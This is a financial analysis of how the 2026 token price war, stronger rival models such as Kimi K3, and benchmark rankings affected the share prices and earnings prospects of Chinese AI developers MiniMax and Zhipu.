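The June price is hard to defend using the forecasts of the time, even for someone who expected rapid growth. GMT8 Press gives a range of US$2.5 billion to US$5 billion for the ARR of leading Chinese developers at the end of 2027. OpenAI's latest private valuation was 34 times its ARR, while Zhipu's market value was about 500 times its ARR. At its highest close, Zhipu would have needed an ARR of about US$4 billion to match OpenAI's ratio. That is in the upper half of the forecast range and would have required a sixteenfold increase in under two years. Even then, a buyer at that price would have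 made no profit on the shares unless investors were still paying more for each dollar of Zhipu's revenue than for OpenAI's.

Changes in sales forecasts are another way to estimate how much of the rise came from growth. Between January and June, analysts raised their forecasts of Zhipu's revenue by nearly 250%, to about three and a half times the earlier level. If the share price had risen in the same proportion, it would have reached about HK$407 from the offer price, or HK$460 from the first-day close. Zhipu closed at almost exactly HK$460 on 22 October. The match is partly luck, since forecasts also changed after June, and faster growth can justify a higher price for each dollar of expected sales. Still, better forecasts explain a rise to several times the offer price much more easily than a rise to 21 times.

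MiniMax's fall is harder to explain by the free float alone. On 3 July its shares closed at HK$346, about three quarters below their March high, and its first lock-up had not yet ended. An investor quoted by Wallstreetcn thought the earlier price had included too much emotion and scarcity premium, but the shares were no easier to buy in early July than in March, and no new independent developer had listed. Fear of the coming release of locked-up shares accounts for some of the fall. The rest most likely came from optimists lowering their valuations after M3's weak reception. With so few shares in circulation, a few owners changing their minds was enough to bring the price down.

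## How did the token price war reduce what the two companies could earn?

Investors who paid more than a hundred times annual sales for MiniMax or Zhipu were counting on fast growth in API revenue, which depends on token prices. Those prices fell through most of 2026. The Japanese broker Daiwa's index of token prices dropped about 25% between August and early November, according to 智通财经's *大和：中国AI Token价格战或重塑行业价值分配 短期看好IaaS相关企业* (2026). Over the same months, OpenAI's average list price fell about 31% and Anthropic's about 47%.

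### The price changes of 2026

API customers pay one price for input, the text they send, and a higher one for output, the text the model writes. Repeated input, such as the same instructions at the top of every request, costs much less because the developer can cache, or store, the work it has already done on that text.

The table shows the main price changes in US dollars per million tokens, excluding cached input. Where a new model replaced or undercut an older one, the table compares the two. The DeepSeek and OpenAI prices up to August come mostly from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* and OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). MiniMax's prices come from Puter's *MiniMax API Pricing* (2026), a guide for programmers that takes them from MiniMax's official page. Prices for the later American models come from Willison's *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (2026).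 The table converts Zhipu's prices from yuan at 6.8 to the dollar.

| Date (2026) | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro (launch) | 1.74 | 3.48 |
| 22 May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.74 → 0.435 | 3.48 → 0.87 |
| 8 June | MiniMax M3 | 0.60 → 0.30 | 2.40 → 1.20 |
| 30 July | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna (small) | 1.00 → 0.20 | 6.00 → 1.20 |
| 30 July | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra (medium) | 2.50 → 2.00 | 15.00 → 12.00 |
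| 17 August | DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak hours | 0.435 → 1.32 | 0.87 → 3.96 |
| 17 August | DeepSeek V4 Flash, peak hours | 0.14 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 1.32 |
| 21 August | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol (large) | 5.00 → 4.00 | 30.00 → 20.00 |
| 26 August | Zhipu GLM-5.3-Flash, against GLM-5.3 | 1.18 → 0.12 | 4.12 → 0.41 |
| 23 September | OpenAI GPT-6 Sol | 4.00 → 2.00 | 20.00 → 10.00 |
| 23 September | OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | 0.20 → 0.10 | 1.20 → 0.50 |
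| 19 October | MiniMax M3.1 Flash, against M3 | 0.30 → 0.15 | 1.20 → 0.60 |
| 26 October | OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra | 2.00 → 1.00 | 12.00 → 5.00 |
| 9 November | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.00 → 8.00 | 50.00 → 40.00 |
| 17 November | OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 10.00 → 8.00 | 50.00 → 40.00 |
| 1 December | Google Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | 2.00 → 4.00 | 10.00 → 20.00 |

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer that competes mainly on price. Felix Wang of Hedgeye, whom 张 cites, thought its V4 models set off the price war in China. The larger model, V4 Pro, kept its full list price for only a few weeks. In *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, Zieminski (2026) compared the company's page with news reports and found that DeepSeek first offered a 75% discount until 31 May, then made it permanent. The smaller model, V4 Flash, cost 14 cents for input and 28 cents for output.

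Several much larger companies then joined in. AI Weekly's *Five Chinese AI Labs Cut Token Prices Up to 99%* lists cuts of 50% to 99% by ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Xiaomi and MiniMax. Some of these were promotions, such as Alibaba's half-price offer tied to a June shopping festival.

American developers followed with price cuts in the summer. Companies with rising AI bills were moving to cheaper Chinese models, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to keep those customers. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after releasing it, which Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted was unusually soon.

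Anthropic's early cuts are harder to see in a list of prices. In August it cancelled a planned increase for Claude Sonnet 5, from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15, as The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts* reported. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1 with input and output prices unchanged but cached input 75% cheaper. Anthropic estimated that this would save typical customers about 25%, and up to 45% on long tasks in which a model repeatedly rereads the same material (Forkast, 2026).

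List prices also don't reflect the free tokens that developers give away. Kausas of Pylon, a company that buys models from several vendors, estimated to The Next Web that one vendor had given Pylon about US$1.6 million of free tokens during the year.

However, DeepSeek more than tripled V4 Pro's peak-hour prices in August, and Google's low prices for Gemini 4 were an introductory offer due to end on 1 December.

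### What happened to the Chinese price advantage

The list prices are hard to compare, because customers use different amounts of input, cached input and output. In a research note of 12 June, JPMorgan combined them by assuming ten tokens of input for each token of output, with 80% of the input cached. The average price of a token is then:

(8 × cached input price + 2 × input price + output price) ÷ 11

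For MiniMax M3, this gives 1.45 yuan per million tokens. JPMorgan's figures for the other Chinese models, which Wallstreetcn reported, were 7.2 yuan for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, 5.45 for Zhipu's GLM-5.1, 1.11 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.38 for V4 Flash. MiniMax was selling M3 for about a quarter of what Zhipu charged for GLM-5.1, but 30% more than DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro, the larger of its two models.

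The next table applies the same formula to later prices, in US cents per million tokens. The ranges for September run from DeepSeek's off-peak price to its peak price.

| Model | Mid-July | 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 16 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.2, then GLM-5.3 | 80 | 80 |
| MiniMax M3 | 21 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 | 32 to 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5 | 11 to 21 |

In mid-July, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5.6 model cost nearly four times as much as MiniMax's M3. On 23 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at 7 cents, a third of M3's price. MiniMax then released a new budget model, M3.1 Flash, at 9 cents, which was still more than Luna. Chinese developers that sold mainly on price were in serious trouble once an American rival charged less.

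Zhipu's discount also shrank, even though the company didn't change the price of its main model. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than four times as much as GLM-5.2 for input and seven times as much for output. By late September, GPT-6 Sol cost 1.7 times as much as GLM-5.3 for input and 2.4 times as much for output.

A model with cheaper tokens can still cost as much to use, because some models need many more tokens than others to finish the same task. Willison cites figures from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, showing that its benchmark cost US$2,503 to run on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and US$2,407 on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, even though Google charged about twice as much per token. For work like that benchmark, Zhipu had no price advantage over Google in October. It would regain one if Google's December price increase lasts.

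### Why token prices keep falling

Running a model has become cheaper. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released on 10 September, has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion of them to read each token and 16 billion to write one. It needs a quarter as much fast memory for its cache as the previous generation, and an eighth as much disk storage. DeepSeek (2026) gave these savings as its reason for cutting prices again that day.

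OpenAI also credited efficiency for its July price cuts. Its model had rewritten some of the software that runs it, which lowered the cost of serving it by 20%, and other experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together these would cut costs by about 30%, far less than Luna's 80% price cut. The rest of the cut must have come from earlier savings or from OpenAI's profit margin.

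Competition turns lower costs into lower prices. Jiang (2026), in *AI for less*, reported that analysts expected further price cuts in China because models were becoming more alike as well as cheaper to run. JPMorgan pointed out that developers can easily test several models on the same work and split their requests among them. An investor interviewed by Wallstreetcn thought that model companies selling only API access would struggle to keep customers and would eventually have to sell agents.

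Open-weight models make this competition harsher, since any company with enough chips can run one and sell access to it without paying for the research. MiniMax limits this by requiring a separate licence for commercial use of its recent text models. But other companies can still compete with MiniMax by hosting DeepSeek's open-weight models.

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can also afford to sell at a loss for years because they have profitable businesses to pay for their models, and they gain in other ways when customers use their clouds. MiniMax and Zhipu have no comparable source of profit. Daiwa expected the price war to favour companies that rent out computing infrastructure, at least in the short term.

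Selling near cost may also bring less lasting benefit than it did in earlier internet businesses. In *Agent驱动全球模型厂MaaS收入爆发，国产模型各有优势*, Guosen Securities analysts 张 and 陈 (2026) wrote that Chinese developers were willing to price close to cost to gain market share. They also argued that language models have weak network effects, meaning that a model, unlike a messaging app, mostly doesn't become more useful as more people use it. If they are right, customers who came for low prices can leave just as easily when a competitor is cheaper.

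### What halving a price does to gross profit

A developer with a gross margin of 17.9%, below the 25.4% MiniMax reported for 2025, would spend US$82.10 on serving customers for every US$100 of revenue. If it halved its price and sold the same number of tokens, revenue would fall to US$50 while the cost stayed at US$82.10. It would lose US$32.10, a gross margin of −64%.

Selling more tokens at that price only increases the loss. The cost per token has to fall by more than 39% before extra volume helps at all. Beyond that point, the volume needed to restore the original gross profit, as a multiple of the old volume, is:

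m ÷ (0.5 − (1 − m) × k)

Here m is the old gross margin and k is the new cost per token divided by the old one. The table shows the results for m = 17.9%.

| Fall in cost per token | Gross margin at half the price | Volume needed to restore gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −64% | Impossible |
| 39% | 0% | Impossible |
| 45% | 10% | 3.7 times |
| 50% | 18% | 2 times |
| 55% | 26% | 1.4 times |
| 61% | 36% | Unchanged |

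Small differences in cost greatly change how much more a developer must sell to make up for lower prices. A developer that cuts its costs by 55% needs 40% more volume, while one that cuts them by 45% must nearly quadruple its volume. DeepSeek's efficiency is dangerous to its rivals because it can set a price at which only it makes money.

The example is harsher than MiniMax's situation in June, because the company's low overall margin came from its consumer apps. In the first nine months of 2025, its gross margin was about 70% on sales to businesses and 4.7% on consumer products, according to Wallstreetcn. At a 70% margin, halving the price with no change in cost still leaves a 40% margin. But gross profit per token falls by 71%, so the company has to sell 3.5 times as many tokens to earn the same gross profit. M3 may also have been cheaper to run. APIYI's *MiniMax M3 launch* (2026) cites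 MiniMax's figure that computing costs for million-token requests were about a twentieth of the previous generation's, but most requests are much shorter.

### Did MiniMax really halve the price of M3?

On 8 June, MiniMax made its special offer on M3 permanent, which left the price customers were already paying unchanged. VentureBeat's *MiniMax M3 debuts eclipsing GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro* shows that M3 cost 30 cents for input and US$1.20 for output under that offer when it launched a week earlier. The previous model, M2.7, had cost the same.

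Customers who bought directly from MiniMax therefore never paid the full price, but some who bought through resellers may have. The *Notice on MiniMax-M3 Model Price Reduction* from CloudBase, a cloud platform that resells the model, lists a cut from 4.2 to 2.1 yuan for input and from 16.8 to 8.4 yuan for output.

The announcement therefore did not change prices for most customers. But investors who had assumed that MiniMax would soon charge twice as much for its new model as for the old one had to remove that increase from their revenue forecasts.

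### How the banks compared MiniMax with Zhipu

By early July, Zhipu had raised its prices by a total of more than 80% for the year, and use of its API had still grown by 400%, according to Wallstreetcn. If customers used the same mix of models throughout, API revenue would have risen to about nine times its earlier level.

JPMorgan said the two companies had run the same experiment with opposite results. It argued that customers wanted more AI computing than developers could supply, and that no developer would willingly cut prices in such a market. On this view, when MiniMax backed away from its list price within a week, it was admitting that customers wouldn't pay extra for M3. JPMorgan also considered prices more reliable than benchmark scores, because companies can train their models to do well on benchmarks.

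Besides cutting its target price for MiniMax by nearly two thirds, it lowered its rating from "overweight" to "neutral". Its new forecasts are a good illustration of how a price war affects profit:

| JPMorgan's forecast of MiniMax's adjusted loss (US$ million) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the M3 price announcement | 309 | 596 | 512 |
| After it | 432 | 940 | 972 |

JPMorgan raised its revenue forecasts for 2026 and 2027 by 34% to 74%. It expected MiniMax to sell far more than it had previously thought, but also to lose US$927 million more over three years. It lowered its revenue forecasts for 2028 to 2030 by 5% to 21% because it doubted that a developer without a leading model could keep earning money.

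JPMorgan raised its forecasts of Zhipu's revenue for 2026 to 2030 by between 26% and 42%, and its share price target from HK$950 to HK$1,400. Its targets valued Zhipu at 57 times expected 2027 sales, about twice the multiple of 29 it gave MiniMax.

Goldman Sachs reacted less strongly. The following week, it lowered its share price target for MiniMax by 14% because it expected the price cut to hurt profit margins. It did not conclude, as JPMorgan had, that the model was weak.

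Goldman's reading has held up better than JPMorgan's. DeepSeek had cut V4 Pro's price by 75% only weeks earlier, and JPMorgan didn't take that as a sign of weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the strongest models, also lowered prices repeatedly in the following months. Developers cut prices when their costs fall, when they want a rival's customers, or when a model disappoints. MiniMax gave up its higher price before asking most customers to pay it, so the experiment JPMorgan described never really took place.

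Zhipu's figures also show that GLM was popular enough for the company to raise its price that spring, but not how customers would respond once good alternatives became much cheaper. Demand for models was growing very quickly in early 2026 as agents became popular. By 7 April, Chinese models had been used more than American ones on OpenRouter for five weeks in a row, according to 张 and 陈. When demand is growing that fast, a company can raise its prices and still gain customers, even if those customers would have bought more at the old price.

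### Did Zhipu's pricing power last?

Zhipu kept its main price through the summer, releasing GLM-5.3 in August at the same price as GLM-5.2, 8 yuan for input and 28 yuan for output. In June, JPMorgan had said it would reconsider its view of Zhipu if a new DeepSeek model forced a sharp cut in GLM's price, or if customers left. Neither had happened by mid-August, and the bank raised its share price target from HK$1,600 to HK$1,800, according to Wallstreetcn's *JPMorgan: GLM-5.3 Upgrade + DeepSeek Price Hike Reshape China's AI Landscape* (2026).

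Ten days later, Zhipu itself introduced a cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash. It cost a tenth as much as GLM-5.3, and half that during an opening promotion, according to Eastmoney. Zhipu now had GLM-5.3 for difficult work and the cheaper model for everything else.

Selling the smaller Flash model at a lower price can make sense, because it brings in customers who would never have paid for GLM-5.3 and Flash costs less to run. But each customer who switches from GLM-5.3 to Flash pays Zhipu 90% less for the same number of tokens. If 30% of GLM-5.3's use moved to Flash, Zhipu's revenue from GLM-5.3's existing customers would drop by 27%, unless they began using more. Zhipu therefore kept its pricing power for its best model, but over a smaller part of the market.

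DeepSeek's August price rise briefly took some pressure off both companies, and MiniMax benefited more. At peak hours, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost as much as MiniMax's M3, and V4 Pro cost three times as much. JPMorgan raised its share price target for MiniMax from HK$160 to HK$260, partly because of this "breathing room", but warned that the benefit depended on a competitor's decision and could disappear.

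It disappeared in less than four weeks. DeepSeek lowered its prices on 10 September, and from 14 September it sent all V4 Pro requests to the cheaper V4.1 Flash. TMTPost said MiniMax and Zhipu were entering an era of "low-price growth", in which they could keep selling more while earning less from each sale.

### Can cheaper tokens bring in more revenue?

OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* argues that when AI gets cheaper, people find it worth using for more kinds of work, and the extra use brings in revenue to pay for better models. For revenue to rise after a 50% price cut, customers have to use more than twice as many tokens. After an 80% cut, they have to use more than five times as many.

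MiniMax's API business offers some evidence that lower prices reduced revenue per customer. Its paying customers grew from about 100 in 2023 to about 2,500 by September 2025. Average revenue per customer halved from about US$12,000 in 2024 to US$6,000 by September 2025, but total revenue from business customers almost tripled in 2025, to US$26 million. These figures can't isolate the effect of price, because MiniMax was also attracting smaller companies that would have spent less anyway.

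Eastmoney reported that both companies' revenue from business customers kept growing quickly in the first half of 2026. Most of the large price cuts came after June, so this growth is weak evidence of their effect. JPMorgan raised its revenue forecasts for MiniMax after the M3 announcement, which is also consistent with OpenAI's argument.

Customers' budgets may weaken the effect. Ars Technica found companies limiting their use of AI because it had become so expensive. If a company has a fixed amount to spend, halving the price lets it use twice as many tokens, but the developer's revenue stays the same. The developer also has to pay for the extra computing.

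MiniMax said that agent tasks cost customers 70% less on M3.1 Flash than on the previous generation. Customers who switched would have to run more than three times as many tasks for MiniMax to earn the same revenue from them.

The strongest objection is that total spending on tokens could rise a great deal while MiniMax and Zhipu lose customers to DeepSeek, OpenAI or the large Chinese clouds. OpenAI can also raise money more easily than the two companies can while it waits for use to grow, although The Standard's *OpenAI slashes prices of smaller models amid rising AI spending scrutiny* cited analysts who thought OpenAI's price cuts could strain even its own finances.

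### How the shares responded

李泽铭, chief investment officer of the investment firm 红蚁资本, told Wallstreetcn that investors in Hong Kong mostly valued these companies as a multiple of their revenue, and that when one developer announced a large price cut, shares across the sector fell together. This makes it hard to identify the damage from any single cut by comparing the two companies.

MiniMax's fall in June began before its price announcement. The shares opened higher on 1 June, the day M3 came out, but closed down 15%. By 12 June they had fallen a further 45% or so, a period that included both the announcement and JPMorgan's downgrade. Zhipu fell nearly as far, losing about 45% between its 29 May high and 12 June, without having cut its prices. General worry about prices, together with the approaching lock-up expiries, is therefore a more likely main explanation for both falls than MiniMax's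 announcement.

MiniMax's shares had recovered from their July slump to about HK$333 by 17 August, the day DeepSeek's higher prices took effect. Relief about the price increase may have contributed, but the shares still dropped the next morning.

Between the morning of 18 August and 22 October, DeepSeek and OpenAI cut their prices again, Anthropic made cached input cheaper, and MiniMax and Zhipu both introduced budget models. Over the same period, MiniMax's shares fell 45% and Zhipu's fell 54%. In June, investors had preferred Zhipu partly because it could charge more. By October, that was no longer enough to support its share price, though other news and a weak market also affected both companies.

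商业周刊 reported that investors responded coolly when the two companies released cheaper models of their own, Zhipu's GLM-5.3-FlashX in September and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in October. MiniMax's shares closed below their offer price three days after the M3.1 Flash release. Leonid Mironov of Gavekal, who had praised the pair trade in June, now found it hard to predict where either company would end up, because American models were better and DeepSeek was the most efficient.

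## What did stronger models from rivals do to the shares?

Zhipu's shares lost nearly half their value over three trading days in July, falling 9% on Thursday the 16th, 28% on Friday and 20% on Monday. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the early hours of that Friday in China, according to *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索* (张, 2026), so Thursday's fall came before the model was out. Rumours of a big Moonshot release had been spreading online, according to *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026), but it's unclear whether they moved the shares.

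Zhipu's shares fell from HK$1,548 at the close on the Thursday, according to JRJ's *刚刚，智谱股价跌近28.49%，市值蒸发1775亿* (2026), to about HK$890 at the close on the Monday. Those two days erased HK$306 billion (US$39 billion) of market value, about a quarter of what the two companies together lost between their highest closes and 22 October.

### What Kimi K3 could do

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and can take in a million tokens at once. Moonshot designed it for long programming jobs with little human supervision. The company reported in its launch post, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence*, that K3 had written a compiler for graphics chips from scratch and designed a small chip, tested in simulation, in one 48-hour run. It also admitted that K3 was weaker overall than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

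The post includes scores for GLM-5.2, some from Zhipu's launch announcement. On SWE Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, K3 scored 42 and GLM-5.2 scored 13. K3's lead was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, where it scored 88.3 and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7.

Independent tests also put K3 ahead of GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index and GLM-5.2 51. Only the two American models that Moonshot had named scored higher than K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned on the first day that early benchmarks might overstate how reliable K3 was in real work. But customers were keen to try it, and Caixin reported that Moonshot ran so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers.

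### Why K3 hurt Zhipu so much

K3 competed for the same customers as GLM-5.2. Both models offered a million-token context and aimed at developers with large codebases and long tasks. GLM-5.2's quality had been the best reason for Zhipu's shares to outperform MiniMax's in June, and K3 took that advantage away after five weeks. (Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had learned to do research as an undergraduate under Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie, according to Tech星球, a Chinese technology publication.)

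Zhipu's price rises had also made it vulnerable. Huxiu's *智谱股价单日暴跌28.5% 市值蒸发超2000亿港元* (2026) reported that some customers had already left for cheaper rivals. On the day K3 came out, an unofficial report was circulating that Zhipu's ARR had reached US$1 billion, four times its level at the end of March, but the shares still collapsed. 张 argues that investors had started to doubt that such growth could continue when a stronger open-weight model could appear at any time.

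张 also suggests that companies might stop paying Zhipu and run K3 themselves. This was a weak reason to sell the shares in July. SemiAnalysis records that Moonshot didn't publish the weights until 27 July, and Moonshot recommended running the model on at least 64 accelerator chips, which few customers have. Other cloud companies could host K3 and sell access, but Artificial Analysis put its average cost at 94 cents a task, against 32 cents for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, so Zhipu still had the cheaper model for work that didn't need the best one.

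Friday's fall also had other causes. The main Hong Kong and mainland indices dropped to new lows for that period, and MiniMax fell 16%. The evidence that K3 was a cause is better for Monday, when Zhipu fell another 20%. Shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 5.4% that day, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), and Chinasoft International, which had a token partnership with Moonshot, gained 35%. Investors were moving money towards companies that K3 might help.

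Zhipu later recovered part of its loss. Judging by the size of its drop on 18 August, it had closed at about HK$1,200 the day before, roughly 35% above its 20 July close but still 22% below its price before K3. MiniMax, at about HK$333 on 17 August, was 30% above its price before K3. DeepSeek's price increase had helped MiniMax in the meantime, so K3 doesn't account for the whole difference, but the comparison suggests that K3 did more lasting damage to Zhipu.

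The next table divides up Zhipu's fall from its highest close, estimated at HK$2,425, to HK$460.80 on 22 October.

| Period | Change in Zhipu's price (HK$) | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June to 16 July, before K3 | −877 | 45% |
| 16 to 20 July, after K3 | −658 | 33% |
| 20 July to 17 August | +310 | −16% |
| 17 August to 22 October | −739 | 38% |

K3 explains at most a third of the total fall, even if it caused all of the losses on 17 and 20 July. It explains less if the August recovery is subtracted from those losses.

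### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August in response to K3. The new model was the same size as GLM-5.2 and improved on it entirely through post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Goldman Sachs called the model another big leap for Chinese AI but kept its neutral rating, according to 第一财经. Four days after the release, Zhipu's shares were down 16.6% by midday and MiniMax's were down 12.2%.

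第一财经 explains that investors had wanted a larger flagship model. Some were also reluctant to buy just before Zhipu published its results. MiniMax's shares fell nearly as far that morning, though it hadn't released anything comparable, so disappointment with GLM-5.3 probably caused only a small part of Zhipu's drop.

Zhipu's new model also faced competition from xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which all released models in the same week. Willison noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point less than GLM-5.2. Alibaba's model has only 27 billion parameters, compared with GLM-5.2's 753 billion, so it is much cheaper to run.

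Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on Saturday 24 October, China time. It scored 55 on the index, against 44 for K3 on the same version of the index, and ranked fourth overall. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) shows that the model improved most at carrying out long tasks. Its score rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but only from 23% to 25% on CritPt, a physics test. Moonshot also cut the price by a third. Some people alleged that others had been paid to praise the model on X, but Artificial Analysis had measured the main gains independently.

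IT-Times' *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026) reported that MiniMax's and Zhipu's shares fell sharply when trading resumed after the announcement. K3.1 Pro can't have caused any of the US$150 billion loss, because Bloomberg calculated that figure before the model came out. The model may have contributed to MiniMax's further fall of about 31% between 22 October and 2 December, but there was much other news in that period.

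### Where the companies' models rank

The Artificial Analysis index combines nine tests that the firm runs itself. They cover office work, programming, science and general knowledge, each of which counts for a quarter of the score, according to *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026). Artificial Analysis regularly replaces old tests with harder ones, so a model's score can fall without any change to the model. Scores in the table are comparable only within a column. A dash marks a missing score.

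| Developer | June and July | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5: 60 | Fable 5.1: 53 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 | GPT-6 Astra: 53 | GPT-6.2 Astra: second place |
| Moonshot | K3: 57 | – | K3.1 Pro: 46 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2: 51 | GLM-5.3-Flash: 42 | GLM-5.3: 32 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro: 44 | V4 Pro: 36 | V4.1 Flash: 33 |
| Xiaomi | – | – | MiMo-V2.6-Pro: 30 |
| Alibaba | – | Qwen3.8 (large): 40 | Qwen3.8 27B: 20 |
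| MiniMax | M3: 44 | – | Not listed |

The November column comes from Artificial Analysis' list of open-weight models, except for OpenAI's position. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had led the full index in late October. Zhipu was within two points of DeepSeek and Xiaomi but 14 points behind Moonshot. Meta's low-cost Muse Ember scored 36, four points more than Zhipu's best model. MiniMax had no model on the list, which predates M4's December release.

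In late October, 商业周刊 placed both companies slightly behind DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi and far behind the American leaders. It compared the two companies' newest models, which were their budget ones, so the ranking is a little unfair to Zhipu.

In Code Arena's blind tests, developers choose the better of two answers to the same request, and the site turns their votes into ratings. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 took first place in July with 1,679 points. That was 84 more than GLM-5.2 had in June. On the standard scale for such ratings, this gap means voters would prefer K3's answer about 62% of the time, so its lead was real but far from overwhelming.

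The two rankings can disagree, because people may prefer a web page that looks good to one with better code. Neither ranking covers everything customers care about, such as speed, reliability and whether the developer has enough computing power to serve them.

### How long does a lead last?

The next table lists the highest-scoring Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index through 2026. Several of the changeover dates are approximate.

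| Leading model | Developer | Period | Time in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 27 January to mid-February | About 2 weeks |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | Mid-February to late April | About 10 weeks |
| Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro (tied) | Moonshot and Xiaomi | Late April to early June at the latest | Up to 6 weeks |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Alibaba | 7 June or earlier to mid-June | At least 1 week |
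| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | Mid-June to 17 July | About 5 weeks |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 17 July to 24 October at the latest | 4 to 14 weeks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | From 24 October | Still first in November |

How long K3 led is uncertain because GLM-5.3 may have overtaken it. In September, Artificial Analysis named the two together as the leading open-weight models. But the average length of a lead doesn't depend on the exact dates. First place changed hands six times in the 270 days between the arrivals of K2.5 and K3.1 Pro, so a lead lasted about six and a half weeks on average, or less if the table misses a leader.

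GLM-5.2's five weeks in first place were too short to support a valuation of Zhipu based on its ranking. Even at the rumoured ARR of US$1 billion, Zhipu would bring in about US$96 million of revenue in that time, and it was worth about US$138 billion at its highest close. That price made sense only if Zhipu could stay near the front for years or keep its customers after losing the lead.

The table also shows the same companies returning to the top. Four Moonshot models led or shared the lead, and two Zhipu models led. A good research team can fall behind and catch up again, and a customer who expects this may not bother to switch. MiniMax had no such record. It came closest on 7 June, when MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) listed M3 at 54.7, second among Chinese models to Qwen3.7 Max at 56.6. Eleven days later, on a harder version of the index, M3 scored 44 and GLM-5.2 scored 51,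 according to WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026).

### Can China support more than ten laboratories?

Alex Liu, an analyst at Bank of America, told Bloomberg that China had more than ten AI laboratories and would end up with fewer. He thought it was too early to say which would survive. Huxiu cites an industry forecast that at most ten developers of general-purpose models would remain in 2027.

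The argument for consolidation rests on the cost of research. Each laboratory has to pay to train a competitive model, however many customers it has, and then pay to train another within months. Ten laboratories that train similar models pay for much the same work ten times, while competition keeps each one's revenue down. A merged company could spread one research budget over more customers.

Consolidation may not happen soon, because Alibaba and Xiaomi can fund models from their other businesses, and MiniMax and Zhipu raised a lot of money in July. New competitors were also still arriving. Meituan, a Zhipu shareholder, released LongCat-2.0, which it said was trained entirely on Chinese chips. Consolidation might also benefit some shareholders, since the surviving companies would face less price competition and a buyer might pay a premium for a struggling one. Investors in October had no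 good way to tell whether MiniMax or Zhipu would be a survivor, a takeover target or neither.

### Can a company earn well without the best model?

Many customers don't need the best model for most of their work. Gordon reports that DoorDash, the American delivery company, uses Kimi for "lower-level work" in programming, and that the crypto company Coinbase halved its AI spending partly by using Kimi and GLM. In one week in July, Chinese models processed 57% of the tokens that American companies used through OpenRouter. MiniMax's models were among the ten most popular on the site that month, despite their lower ranking.

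Token counts can exaggerate a company's earnings, however. GLM-5.2's output tokens cost less than a tenth as much as Fable 5's. If Chinese tokens cost a tenth as much as American ones on average, a 57% share of tokens would be only about 12% of spending. OpenRouter's users are also mostly developers who can switch models easily, so its figures may not represent large companies.

Stronger models from rivals probably matter less where customers choose a product for other reasons. Zhipu's customers who want a model on their own machines can't buy one from Anthropic, however highly its models rank. Most of MiniMax's 2025 revenue came from consumer apps, whose users probably care more about the characters and videos than about scores in physics or programming. But in the spring, investors had paid high valuations for fast growth in API sales to programmers, who can compare models directly and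 have the least reason to stay with a weaker one.

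## Why did profit seem further away?

MiniMax and Zhipu published their results for the first half of 2026 in late August. Both had grown very fast by selling API access, but their losses, excluding accounting charges, were larger than a year earlier. The figures in the table come from each company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), with Zhipu's converted at 6.72 yuan to the dollar.

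| First half, US$ million | MiniMax 2025 | MiniMax 2026 | Zhipu 2025 | Zhipu 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30.4 | 116.6 | 28.4 | 141.9 |
| Of which API platform | 9.2 | 73.9 | 4.3 | 122.8 |
| Gross profit | 3.7 | 20.8 | 14.2 | 37.4 |
| Gross margin | 12.1% | 17.9% | 50.0% | 26.4% |
| Research spending | 124.3 | 296.9 | 237.3 | 317.1 |
| Total loss | 402.2 | 358.0 | 350.9 | 308.3 |
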